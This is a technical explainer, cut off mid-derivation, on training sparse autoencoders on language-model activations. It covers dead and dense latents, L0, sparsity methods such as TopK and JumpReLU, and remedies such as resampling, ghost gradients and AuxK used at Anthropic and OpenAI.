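# Dead latents, dense latents and the choice of L0 in sparse autoencoders

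## What a sparse autoencoder is, and the three numbers that describe its health

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), every layer of the language model computes a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If training goes well, each direction corresponds to one property of the text that the language model represents, such as its language or an unclosed quotation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted a large number of interpretable units from a one-layer transformer, and much of current practice descends from it. Three numbers give a first idea of whether training worked: how many directions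 are never used, how many are used on a large share of inputs, and how many are used per token on average.

Reading the individual neurons, i.e. the coordinates of the activation vector, is the obvious alternative to using an SAE, but it works badly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons. In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give many thousands of properties a direction each, and the overlap between directions causes only small errors as long as few properties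 are present at once. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the activations, on this hypothesis, as a dense, compressed version of a sparse, expanded space. The SAE is meant to undo the compression. According to Anthropic's summary of *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 units.

Many papers use "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for the SAE unit that should capture it. The unit may not match the property, so it helps to keep "feature" for the property and "latent" for the unit.

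### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $n$ latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues introduced, with the activation function left general, the SAE computes

$$\pi = W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c, \qquad z=\sigma(\pi), \qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b .$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction $e_i$ of one latent. Its dot product with $x-b$, plus a bias $c_i$, gives the latent's pre-activation $\pi_i$. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these values to zero and outputs the strengths $z_i$. The decoder weights its directions $v_i$, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by these strengths to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i v_i$. Some designs don't subtract $b$ in the encoder and only add it in the decoder.

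Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda S(z)+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes with many active latents, and the optional third term serves other purposes such as reviving unused latents. The first two terms pull against each other. With a dictionary of fixed size, a lower error generally requires more active latents.

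### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is L0. But this count changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Bricken and colleagues instead used the L1 penalty $S(z)=\sum_i z_i$, together with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. For a single latent whose decoder direction has length one and whose correct strength is $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$. Its minimum lies at $z=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore removes weak activations, as intended, but also understates all the strong ones. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, treat this shrinkage as the main defect of L1 training. Their Gated SAE separates the decision whether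 a latent fires from the estimate of how strongly. The L1 penalty can also fall without any gain in sparsity. Halving every $z_i$ and doubling the decoder columns halves the penalty but changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, so training usually holds the decoder columns at length one. L1 training sets L0 only indirectly, through the choice of $\lambda$.

TopK sets L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and set the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ and no sparsity penalty is needed. However, a token that carries little information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. Gao and colleagues consider this likely suboptimal and would rather constrain the average L0.

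BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, lets the number of active latents vary between inputs by keeping the $m\times k$ largest activations across a batch of $m$ inputs. The average is still $k$, but in one of the paper's SAEs the count for individual inputs ranged from one to more than 80, with a peak at the low end from the marker that opens each text. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule so that the code for one token doesn't depend on the others in its batch. The threshold is the average of the smallest activation kept in each batch. On new text, L0 is then close to $k$ but not exactly $k$.

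JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, passes pre-activations above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) trains this with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. The number of active latents has no usable gradient on any single input, but its average over many inputs does, and the paper estimates that gradient from pre-activations in a narrow band around the threshold. Slightly raising a threshold removes the latent's weakest firings, which increases the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ for each firing removed, and training settles where these two effects balance.

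L0 again depends on a coefficient, which has to be tuned for each model. To get an L0 near 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues needed coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A variant in *Jumping Ahead* avoids most of this tuning by penalising the squared relative distance from a target L0.

### L0 as a sum of activation frequencies

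The activation frequency or density $p_i$ of a latent is the share of inputs on which $z_i$ is above zero. A dead latent has a frequency of zero, or too low to register over some stated window. A dense latent fires on more than a stated share of tokens, commonly 10%. L0 ties the two together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$L_0=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(z_i>0)\Big]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i .$$

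This holds whether or not latents tend to fire together. The mean frequency is therefore $L_0/n$. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), for example, 32 active latents out of 4,096 give a mean of 0.0078. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents with $k=32$ on GPT-2 small, among other configurations. Its mean frequency is one token in 4,096, so a latent that fires on 10% of tokens fires about 400 times as often as average.

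A few dense latents can account for a large share of L0. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, and 40 of the latents each fire on 30% of tokens. Those 40 contribute $40\times0.3=12$ to L0, so 0.25% of the dictionary accounts for 15% of the activations. The other 15,960 latents contribute the remaining 68, with a mean frequency of about 0.43%. If 8,000 of them are dead, the 7,960 live ones must contribute all 68, and their mean frequency is about 0.85%. TopK fixes L0, so when a latent dies, the others must fire more often on average.

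Real SAEs have milder versions of this. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents of several GPT-2 small SAEs by hand and repeatedly found the same four: two that track how late or early a token comes in the text (active on about 40% and 35% of tokens), one tied to the first position (30%) and one tied to repetitive text (20%). Together these account for an average of 1.25 active latents per token. At the other extreme, one of their configurations had 2,048 latents and $k=512$, which gives a mean frequency of 25%, so the average latent is dense by definition, whatever it represents.

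The cut-off for "dense" can change how SAE types compare. In the *Jumping Ahead* experiments on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. With a 1% cut-off, the Gated SAEs had about as many as the JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more where L0 was high. The share of latents above 10% never reached 0.06%, but in a dictionary of 131,072, 0.06% is about 79 latents, which would add nearly eight to L0 if each fired on exactly 10% of tokens.

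### Why a silent latent stays silent

A latent that never fires cannot learn from the reconstruction error. Write $r=x-\hat{x}$ for what the reconstruction missed on one input. The gradients for the latent's two directions are

$$\frac{\partial\|r\|^2}{\partial v_i}=-2\,z_i\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial\|r\|^2}{\partial e_i}=-2\,(v_i\cdot r)\,\sigma'_i\,(x-b),$$

where $\sigma'_i$ is one if the latent is active and zero if it is not. When the latent is off, $z_i$ and $\sigma'_i$ are both zero, and so are both gradients. The decoder direction might point exactly along the missing part, making $v_i\cdot r$ large, and the product would still be zero. If the latent is off on every input, its weights stay where they are. It can come back only by accident, because the shared offset $b$ moves or, under TopK, because the pre-activations of other latents drop below its own.

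The sparsity terms in the loss don't revive dead latents. L1 reduces the activation of active latents and has no effect on inactive ones, so it can deactivate a latent but cannot reactivate it. A JumpReLU threshold gets a gradient only from pre-activations in a narrow band around it. Remedies therefore have to supply a training signal from another source. AuxK, for example, adds a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

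### "Dead" depends on the window

We can only observe that a latent has been silent so far. If it fires independently on each token with frequency $p$, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$. A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens therefore has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of looking dead over a window of 10 million tokens. Over one million tokens the chance is 90%, and over 100 million it is less than one in 20,000. Actual firings are not independent, since a latent for a rare subject may fire ten times in one document and then not for a long while. If it always fired in bursts of ten, the same average rate would mean one burst per 100 million tokens, and the latent would look dead over 10 million tokens about 90% of the time.

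Published work uses such different windows that a percentage of dead latents is hard to compare with others unless its window is given. Gao and colleagues and Lawson and colleagues flag a latent during training after it has not fired for 10 million tokens. The text-to-speech SAE had no dead latents under a stricter limit of one million tokens, though with a mean frequency of 0.0078 its average latent fires about 7,800 times in that many tokens. For an SAE on a weather model, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses a window of five million node embeddings, the activation vectors at the points of the model's grid. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses the preceding epoch, one pass through the training data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts latents that never fire across its evaluation set after training, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) also counts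 those that fire less often than a small threshold. *Jumping Ahead* counts a latent as dead if it fires less than once per 10 million tokens, measured over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That sample is barely more than 10 million tokens, so a latent that fires once in it counts as dead and one that fires twice does not.

### The usual scores

The three numbers do not measure reconstruction quality. The simplest measure of that is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so most authors divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. The result, the fraction of variance unexplained, is zero for a perfect reconstruction and one for an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean. Variance explained is usually one minus this figure, but definitions vary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability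 in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in each dimension, so a reconstruction that is off by the same vector on every input would get a perfect score.

All these versions weight errors by size, which is a poor guide to what the language model uses. At the first position of a text, the activations of GPT-2 small are more than ten times their usual length in most layers. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs reconstruct these vectors unusually well by normalised error, yet replacing the originals with the reconstructions at those layers worsens the language model's predictions more at that position than at other positions.

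Loss recovered measures this second effect. One runs the language model with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and records its cross-entropy (CE), the average error of its next-token predictions:

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}-\text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{original}}} .$$

The denominator comes from replacing the activation with zeros, which raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE inserted is what one would expect of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The raw increase in cross-entropy avoids this problem, and *Jumping Ahead* uses it as its main measure. However, it depends only on the sum $\hat{x}$, and two SAEs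 can produce equally good sums from quite different latents.

Because error falls as L0 rises, researchers rarely compare SAEs on error alone. They train each design at several levels of sparsity, plot error or loss against L0 in a sparsity–reconstruction plot, and prefer the design with the lower error at a given L0. The papers on Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all rely largely on such plots to support their designs. Gao and colleagues point out that this ranking fails in the limit, because an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly without having found any structure. Experiments on synthetic data have since pointed to a more practical problem, which is that an SAE with the wrong L0 can rank best.

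Sparse probing tests the latents themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the SAEBench test suite, defines it as logistic regression that may use only a few latents to classify texts by attributes such as language or profession. High accuracy with few latents suggests that the SAE has isolated the attribute. Gao and colleagues ran a version with 61 yes-or-no tasks and a single latent for each, and the scores first improved and then worsened as $k$ grew. They concede that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It can only find features that somebody has thought to label, and 61 tasks cover at most 61 latents out of thousands or millions. Their probe also reads the pre-activation, before TopK has chosen which latents fire, so a latent could in principle score well and still be dead.

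## Dead latents in the large dictionaries built at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dead latents became a practical problem as soon as researchers trained wide dictionaries. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Some latents stopped firing during training, and many others nearly did. In one SAE, the activation frequencies formed two groups, one around $10^{-5}$ and one around $10^{-7}$. On informal inspection, almost all latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were. Anthropic named the rarer group the "ultralow density cluster" and considered it an artifact of SAE training. Longer training killed more of these latents, so they were probably dying slowly. A count of dead latents misses them while they still fire occasionally.

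High learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and very long training seemed to increase the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later noticed, also informally, that lower learning rates led to fewer dead latents.

### Resampling

Anthropic's first remedy, resampling, gives each dead latent new weights. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, Anthropic looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. At 8,192 activation vectors per step this is a window of about 102 million, ten times the one that later became common. It then computed the SAE's loss $\ell(x)$ on 819,200 inputs and drew one input $x^*$ for each dead latent, with probability

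$$p(x^*)=\frac{\ell(x^*)^2}{\sum_x \ell(x)^2}.$$

An input with three times the loss is therefore nine times as likely to be drawn. The latent's new weights come from this input:

$$v_i\leftarrow\frac{x^*}{\|x^*\|},\qquad e_i\leftarrow 0.2\,\bar{e}\,\frac{x^*}{\|x^*\|},\qquad c_i\leftarrow 0,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average length of the live latents' encoder directions. The last step resets the optimiser's running averages for all the changed weights.

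Resampling adds no new term to the loss. A resampled latent normally has a positive pre-activation on inputs that resemble $x^*$, so the ordinary reconstruction gradient reaches it again. Its decoder direction also points at something the SAE reconstructs badly. The factor 0.2 makes the latent fire weakly at first so that it disturbs the other latents less. The loss still jumped at each resampling, and training diverged if resampling was too frequent. Latents that died in the last 90% of the million-step run were never resampled.

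Anthropic reports that resampling dead latents gave a lower total loss and more latents in the interpretable group than leaving them alone or restarting them with random weights. But it gives no figures for this comparison, and says its design choices are supported by intuition and anecdotal evidence.

### Why the ultra-rare latents shared an encoder direction

For *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of another one-layer model. None were dead, but about 60% were ultra-rare, firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. In one of Anthropic's own SAEs, he counted 4% dead and 7% ultra-rare. He suspected the difference came from his simpler resampling, which restarted latents with random weights. Removing the ultra-rare latents lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

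Surprisingly, nearly all of these latents had almost the same encoder direction. Of these latents, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder vectors had no common direction. A second SAE with a different random seed learned almost the same encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96), which made the direction look like a real property of the language model. But Nanda couldn't interpret it, and when he forced a new SAE to avoid it, another group of ultra-rare latents formed around a different direction.

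A commenter on Nanda's post proposed that the ultra-rare latents were slowly dying, because a latent's weights change only when it fires. The commenter also computed the dot product $e_i\cdot v_i$ between each latent's encoder and decoder directions. In Anthropic's SAE it was close to one for frequent latents but spread widely around zero for ultra-rare ones, and Nanda's SAE showed a similar pattern. A latent with a dot product near zero writes a direction unrelated to the one it detects, so it is unlikely to be reconstructing a feature.

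In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the company explained where the shared direction comes from. Suppose a latent fires but its decoder direction is no use for reconstruction. The L1 penalty $\lambda z_i$ then dominates, and a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the encoder direction by

$$\Delta e_i=-\eta\lambda\,(x-b).$$

Some of the language model's neurons are only weakly active on any text. For such a neuron $j$, $x_j-b_j\approx-b_j$ on every input, so each step adds roughly $\eta\lambda b_j$ to the latent's weight on it, and these additions build up. The weight times the input $-b_j$ is negative, which gives the latent a second negative bias on top of its actual one. Its weights on the other neurons shrink towards zero. Anthropic found that the ultra-rare latents had almost all their encoder weight on weakly active neurons. This also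 explains the agreement between seeds, because the language model determines which neurons are weakly active, not the SAE's starting weights. The decoder directions stay random because the latents never learn to reconstruct anything useful.

The L1 penalty had suppressed these latents before they became useful, so the shared direction was not a hidden feature. If the same process continues, it produces dead latents.

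### Ghost gradients

Resampling acts only at a few moments. A method that Anthropic called ghost grads, which appeared in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), trains dead latents at every step. Let $D$ be the set of latents that have not fired for two million tokens, and let $r=x-\hat x$ again be what the reconstruction missed. The SAE runs a second time with only the latents in $D$ and with an exponential in place of the ReLU:

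$$g=\sum_{i\in D}e^{\pi_i}v_i,\qquad s=\frac{\|r\|}{2\|g\|},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}=\kappa\,\|r-s\,g\|^2 .$$

The factor $s$ makes the dead latents' output half as long as $r$, and $\kappa$ makes the new loss as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. Training treats both as constants. Apart from the factor $\kappa$, the gradient for a dead latent's encoder direction is

$$-2\,s\,e^{\pi_i}\,\big(v_i\cdot(r-s\,g)\big)\,(x-b).$$

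This is the ordinary gradient with the ReLU's slope replaced by $e^{\pi_i}$, which is positive however negative $\pi_i$ is. Training pushes $\pi_i$ up if the latent's decoder direction points towards the missing part, and down if it points away.

Anthropic chose the factor of one half so that dead latents would tend to receive a signal to fire more strongly. By the formula above, however, raising all dead pre-activations together lowers the loss only if $g$ is within 60 degrees of $r$. Random decoder directions in a high-dimensional space start at roughly 90 degrees to $r$, so they have to turn towards it first.

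*A note on ghost grads* points out that several independent implementations of the method added the decoder bias $b$ to the dead latents' output. Since $r$ already has $b$ subtracted, this trains the dead latents on the wrong target.

With ghost gradients, Anthropic reported few dead latents and often none. At an equal number of live latents, these SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones. Ghost gradients roughly double the compute, but resampling could leave more than half of the latents dead in very large SAEs. Suppose a share $\delta$ of an SAE's $n$ latents is dead, and a remedy keeps all latents alive but multiplies the compute per latent by $f$. A smaller SAE trained with the remedy needs only $(1-\delta)n$ latents to have as many live ones, so it uses less compute when $f(1-\delta)<1$. With $f=2$, the dead share must be above 50%.

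Anthropic reported in February that ghost gradients were a big improvement for one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. It had also found a bug that treated all latents as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The benefit may therefore have come partly from something other than reviving dead latents, and Anthropic said it did not understand well when or why the method helped.

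### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients. *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) reports fewer than 1% dead latents over a window of 10 million inputs, and no improvement in loss from adding either method. The new setup starts with $W_{\text{enc}}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions are initially equal. It also raises the L1 coefficient from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, which gives latents some time before the penalty can suppress them. Anthropic didn't ablate every change, so we can't attribute the low rate of dead latents to any one of them.

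The gradients suggest why equal directions help. With equal directions, a latent initially fires only on inputs that its decoder direction points towards. As long as the SAE's initial output is small, $r$ is close to $x-b$, so $v_i\cdot r$ is positive whenever the latent fires, and the gradient strengthens it. If the two directions are random and independent, $v_i\cdot r$ is negative about half the time, and the gradient weakens the latent on those inputs. The transpose makes the ordinary reconstruction gradient favourable at the start, when latents die most easily, without an additional loss.

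This argument fails if the initial output is too large. With random decoder directions of length $a$, a ReLU encoder equal to their transpose and zero biases, the expected initial output is

$$\hat x\approx\frac{n\,a^2}{2d}\,x .$$

The initial reconstruction exceeds $x$ once there are more than 200 latents per dimension, at the length $a=0.1$ that Anthropic suggests for most cases. Then $r$ points away from $x$ and the gradient weakens the latents that fire. Anthropic observed that the initial reconstruction error grew with the number of latents, and warned that this might cause problems in sufficiently wide SAEs.

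OpenAI independently chose the same initialization. Gao and colleagues tested it by itself in an SAE with about 130,000 latents on GPT-2 small and $k=32$, and found that it substantially reduced the reconstruction error. They let the encoder and decoder differ afterwards. In Nanda's trained SAE, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, even without the ultra-rare latents. Anthropic had noticed that when latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder directions tilt apart, which helps to distinguish the corresponding features and is a reason not to keep the encoder and decoder equal.

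### How many latents were alive in the large SAEs

A month after the April update, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this setup to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs and counted latents that did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, had 7% dead latents, also measured over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead in an SAE with two million latents on GPT-2 small when they trained it without measures against dead latents.

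The effective dictionary size is the number of latents still in use, $n_{\text{live}}=(1-\delta)\,n$:

| SAE | Latents | Dead share | Live latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4, with remedies | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |
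| GPT-2 small, without remedies | 2 million | up to 90% | 0.2 million or more |

Widening the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet still increased the number of live latents, but less than proportionally. The large SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only 4.3 times as many live ones. The GPT-4 SAE was about half as wide as the large Claude SAE but had more live latents.

The April figure of under 1% did not hold for the largest dictionaries. Anthropic had written that it could go to "single digit millions" of latents without issues, but a third of the latents were dead in its 4.2-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The training loss did not reveal the problem either. Templeton and colleagues chose the length of the largest run to minimise the loss for a given amount of compute, yet 65% of its latents were dead. Some of these may activate very rarely rather than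 never, but only a count over a much larger sample could show this.

The two SAEs differ in language model, layer, width, activation function and training length, so the gap between 65% and 7% does not measure the effect of OpenAI's remedies. They may also differ in L0, which matters because *SynthSAEBench* found dead latents at low L0 on synthetic data. TopK itself probably does not explain the gap. OpenAI's ReLU baselines had no more dead latents than its TopK SAEs, but they also had remedies, which were resampling on GPT-2 small and a gradual start of the L1 penalty on GPT-4. OpenAI's ablation is much better evidence of the remedies' effect.

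### AuxK

OpenAI combined the transpose with AuxK, an auxiliary loss that is simpler than ghost gradients but has the same target. On each input, Gao and colleagues take the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, a set $A(x)$, and let these reconstruct $r$:

$$\hat r=\sum_{i\in A(x)}\pi_i\,v_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\|r-\hat r\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|r\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

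They set $\alpha$ to about 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the number of dimensions, for example 512 on GPT-2 small. With $r$ held fixed and $\pi_i$ positive, the gradients for a selected latent are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial v_i}=-2\,\pi_i\,(r-\hat r),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial e_i}=-2\,\big(v_i\cdot(r-\hat r)\big)(x-b).$$

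These are the gradients an active latent would get if it were trained only to reconstruct the remaining error. The decoder direction turns towards that error, and the encoder learns to detect the inputs on which it occurs. Once the latent's pre-activation is large enough to rank in the ordinary top $k$, the latent trains normally.

In the ablation on GPT-2 small (two million latents, $k=32$), the number of dead latents spiked early in training. It then generally fell in runs that used AuxK, the transpose initialization or both. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to combining the two. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the pre-activations from the main pass. By the earlier rule with $f=1.1$, it is worth using when more than 9% of latents would otherwise be dead. However, AuxK fails on some models whose average activation lies far from zero.

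### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

In the January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Conerly and colleagues moved to JumpReLU SAEs and tried to keep latents alive from the first step. They set each latent's encoder bias on a sample of data so that the latent fires on a share $10{,}000/n$ of inputs. The initial L0 is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{10{,}000}{n}=10{,}000,$$

whatever the width. In a dictionary of 33.5 million latents, each would fire about once per 3,400 inputs, or some 3,000 times in a window of 10 million. The ordinary reconstruction gradient thus reaches every latent at the start. The sparsity coefficient begins at zero and rises over the whole of training, so L0 comes down gradually.

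The encoder again starts from the decoder's transpose, now multiplied by $d/n$ when the SAE reconstructs its own input. This scaling cancels the factor of $n$ in the earlier estimate of the initial output, so it presumably addresses the large initial errors that Anthropic had seen in wide SAEs.

For latents that go silent anyway, there is a "pre-act loss". With $\theta_i$ for the latent's threshold, it is

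$$\mathcal{L}_P=\lambda_P\sum_i\max(0,\;\theta_i-\pi_i)\,\|v_i\|,\qquad \lambda_P=3\times10^{-6}.$$

Anthropic's formula has the latent's output $f_i$ in place of the pre-activation $\pi_i$. This must be a slip or loose notation, because a silent latent's output is zero and would pass almost no gradient to the encoder. With $\pi_i$, the gradient on the pre-activation is $-\lambda_P\|v_i\|$ on every input where the latent is below its threshold, however far below. The coefficient $\lambda_P$ has to be tiny because the loss acts on nearly all inputs, whereas the other terms affect a latent only on the rare inputs where it fires.

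The pre-act loss moves a latent's encoder direction towards the average of the inputs on which the latent does not fire. For a dead latent this is the average of all inputs, so the loss pushes every dead latent in the same direction. Unlike AuxK, the loss does not use the reconstruction error, so it gives the decoder direction no information about what to represent. The decoder direction can learn from that error only after the latent fires again. Anthropic calls the loss extremely helpful against dead latents and considers the bias initialisation important, but it does not publish the share of dead latents with and without them and says that it has not extensively ablated its choices. The recipe is plausible, but OpenAI's remedies have better published support.

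### What is in use, and whether revived latents are useful

In 2025 and 2026, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs are usually trained with AuxK, often with the encoder initialized to the transpose of the decoder. Anthropic also used this initialization when it replicated TopK and Gated SAEs. Its own 2025 method for training JumpReLU SAEs spread slowly. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* suggests that most people ignored it at first because it came without code, benchmarks or theory, and reports that SAELens, a widely used training library, now supports it. Resampling and ghost gradients matter mostly for reading older results.

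The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a guide for users of its SAE library, recommends an even simpler loss that raises the pre-activations of all latents that did not fire in the current batch. A healthy latent with a frequency of $10^{-5}$ has a 96% chance of not firing in a batch of 4,096 tokens, so the loss will usually raise its pre-activations too. The guide advises a small coefficient because a large one may lead the SAE to learn spurious features that lower the loss. It also warns that a lower dead count can come from latents that only add "dense" noise.

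This warning is justified, because firing is weak evidence that a latent is useful. Nanda's SAE had 16,384 latents that were not dead. Removing the ultra-rare ones left about 6,600 and barely changed the loss recovered.

Some evidence suggests that revived latents are useful. Resampling increased the number of latents in Anthropic's interpretable group, and Gao and colleagues report that having many dead latents makes reconstruction error substantially worse. They also did not find a separate group of ultra-rare latents in their SAEs. I would not rely on this last finding, because AuxK treats latents that fire less than about once per 10 million tokens as dead and pushes them to fire more, and Anthropic's rare group fired at roughly that rate. Gao and colleagues also write that many activations of their latents, especially on GPT-4, do not yet have a single clear meaning.

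All of this evidence is about whole SAEs and doesn't separate latents that died and came back from latents that never died. A more direct test would be to remove the revived latents as a group, as Nanda did with the ultra-rare ones, and measure how much the language model's loss increases. The baseline would be the increase from removing the same number of latents that fire about as often but never died.

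## The same autoencoder on GPT-2 and AlphaFold3: death caused by an off-centre mean

On some networks, most latents are dead before training starts, whereas the remedies from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly treat dead latents as a problem that arises during training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with the same design, settings and auxiliary losses on many networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules.

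The standard SAE in these experiments was a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents and $k=64$, trained for 100,000 steps on about 410 million tokens. For each network, Simon and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on 100,000 held-out examples, a much shorter window than the usual 10 million. They could train an SAE without dead latents on every language model they tried, but on many protein and vision models, most latents were dead even with the best settings. The type of data doesn't fully explain this difference, because the dead share on ESM3, a protein language model, ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

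The SAE was the same each time, so the cause had to lie in the activations. In layers where many latents die, a few dimensions of the activation vector have a large value on every token and vary little around it. Simon and colleagues call these dimension-level outliers. They differ from unusual tokens, such as the first token of a text in GPT-2 small, whose activation vector has a very large norm. Because dimension-level outliers are present on every input, they move the mean activation far from zero.

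### A constant part and a varying part

Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of one. Encoder directions start as random vectors of length one, and the SAE's biases start at zero. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension receives $+10$ from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of $-0.01$ receives $-10$. The other dimensions' combined contribution has a standard deviation of about one, so the first latent is positive on practically every input and the second on practically none. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on the large dimension are positive on some inputs and not on others.

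The same split works for any set of activations. With $\mu$ for the mean activation vector and $e_i$ for the latent's encoder direction, the pre-activation at the start of training is

$$\pi_i=e_i\cdot x=\underbrace{e_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{e_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift is the same for every input, and the signal varies. Which of them dominates depends on the outlier severity,

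$$\gamma=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is here the vector of standard deviations of the individual dimensions, not the activation function. If $\gamma$ is far below one, the activations are roughly centred and the signal decides when a latent fires. If $\gamma$ is 15, the shifts differ between latents about 15 times as much as a typical signal varies between inputs.

Simon and colleagues rescale every token's vector to a common length before they measure $\gamma$, but train the SAEs on the original vectors. Doubling the length of a token's vector doubles all its pre-activations, so the same latents rank in the top $k$. But the length does affect $\sigma$, and tokens of very different lengths make $\gamma$ look too small. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, the rescaling raises $\gamma$ by a factor of 5.3 in the median layer. Without it, the layers with higher $\gamma$ in that model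 have fewer dead latents.

### Two death rates from one number

The death rate at initialisation follows from a property of random directions. The dot product of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions with a fixed vector of length $L$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $L/\sqrt d$. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$. For a typical input, the signals have a standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$, because the average squared length of $x-\mu$ is the sum of the variances of all dimensions.

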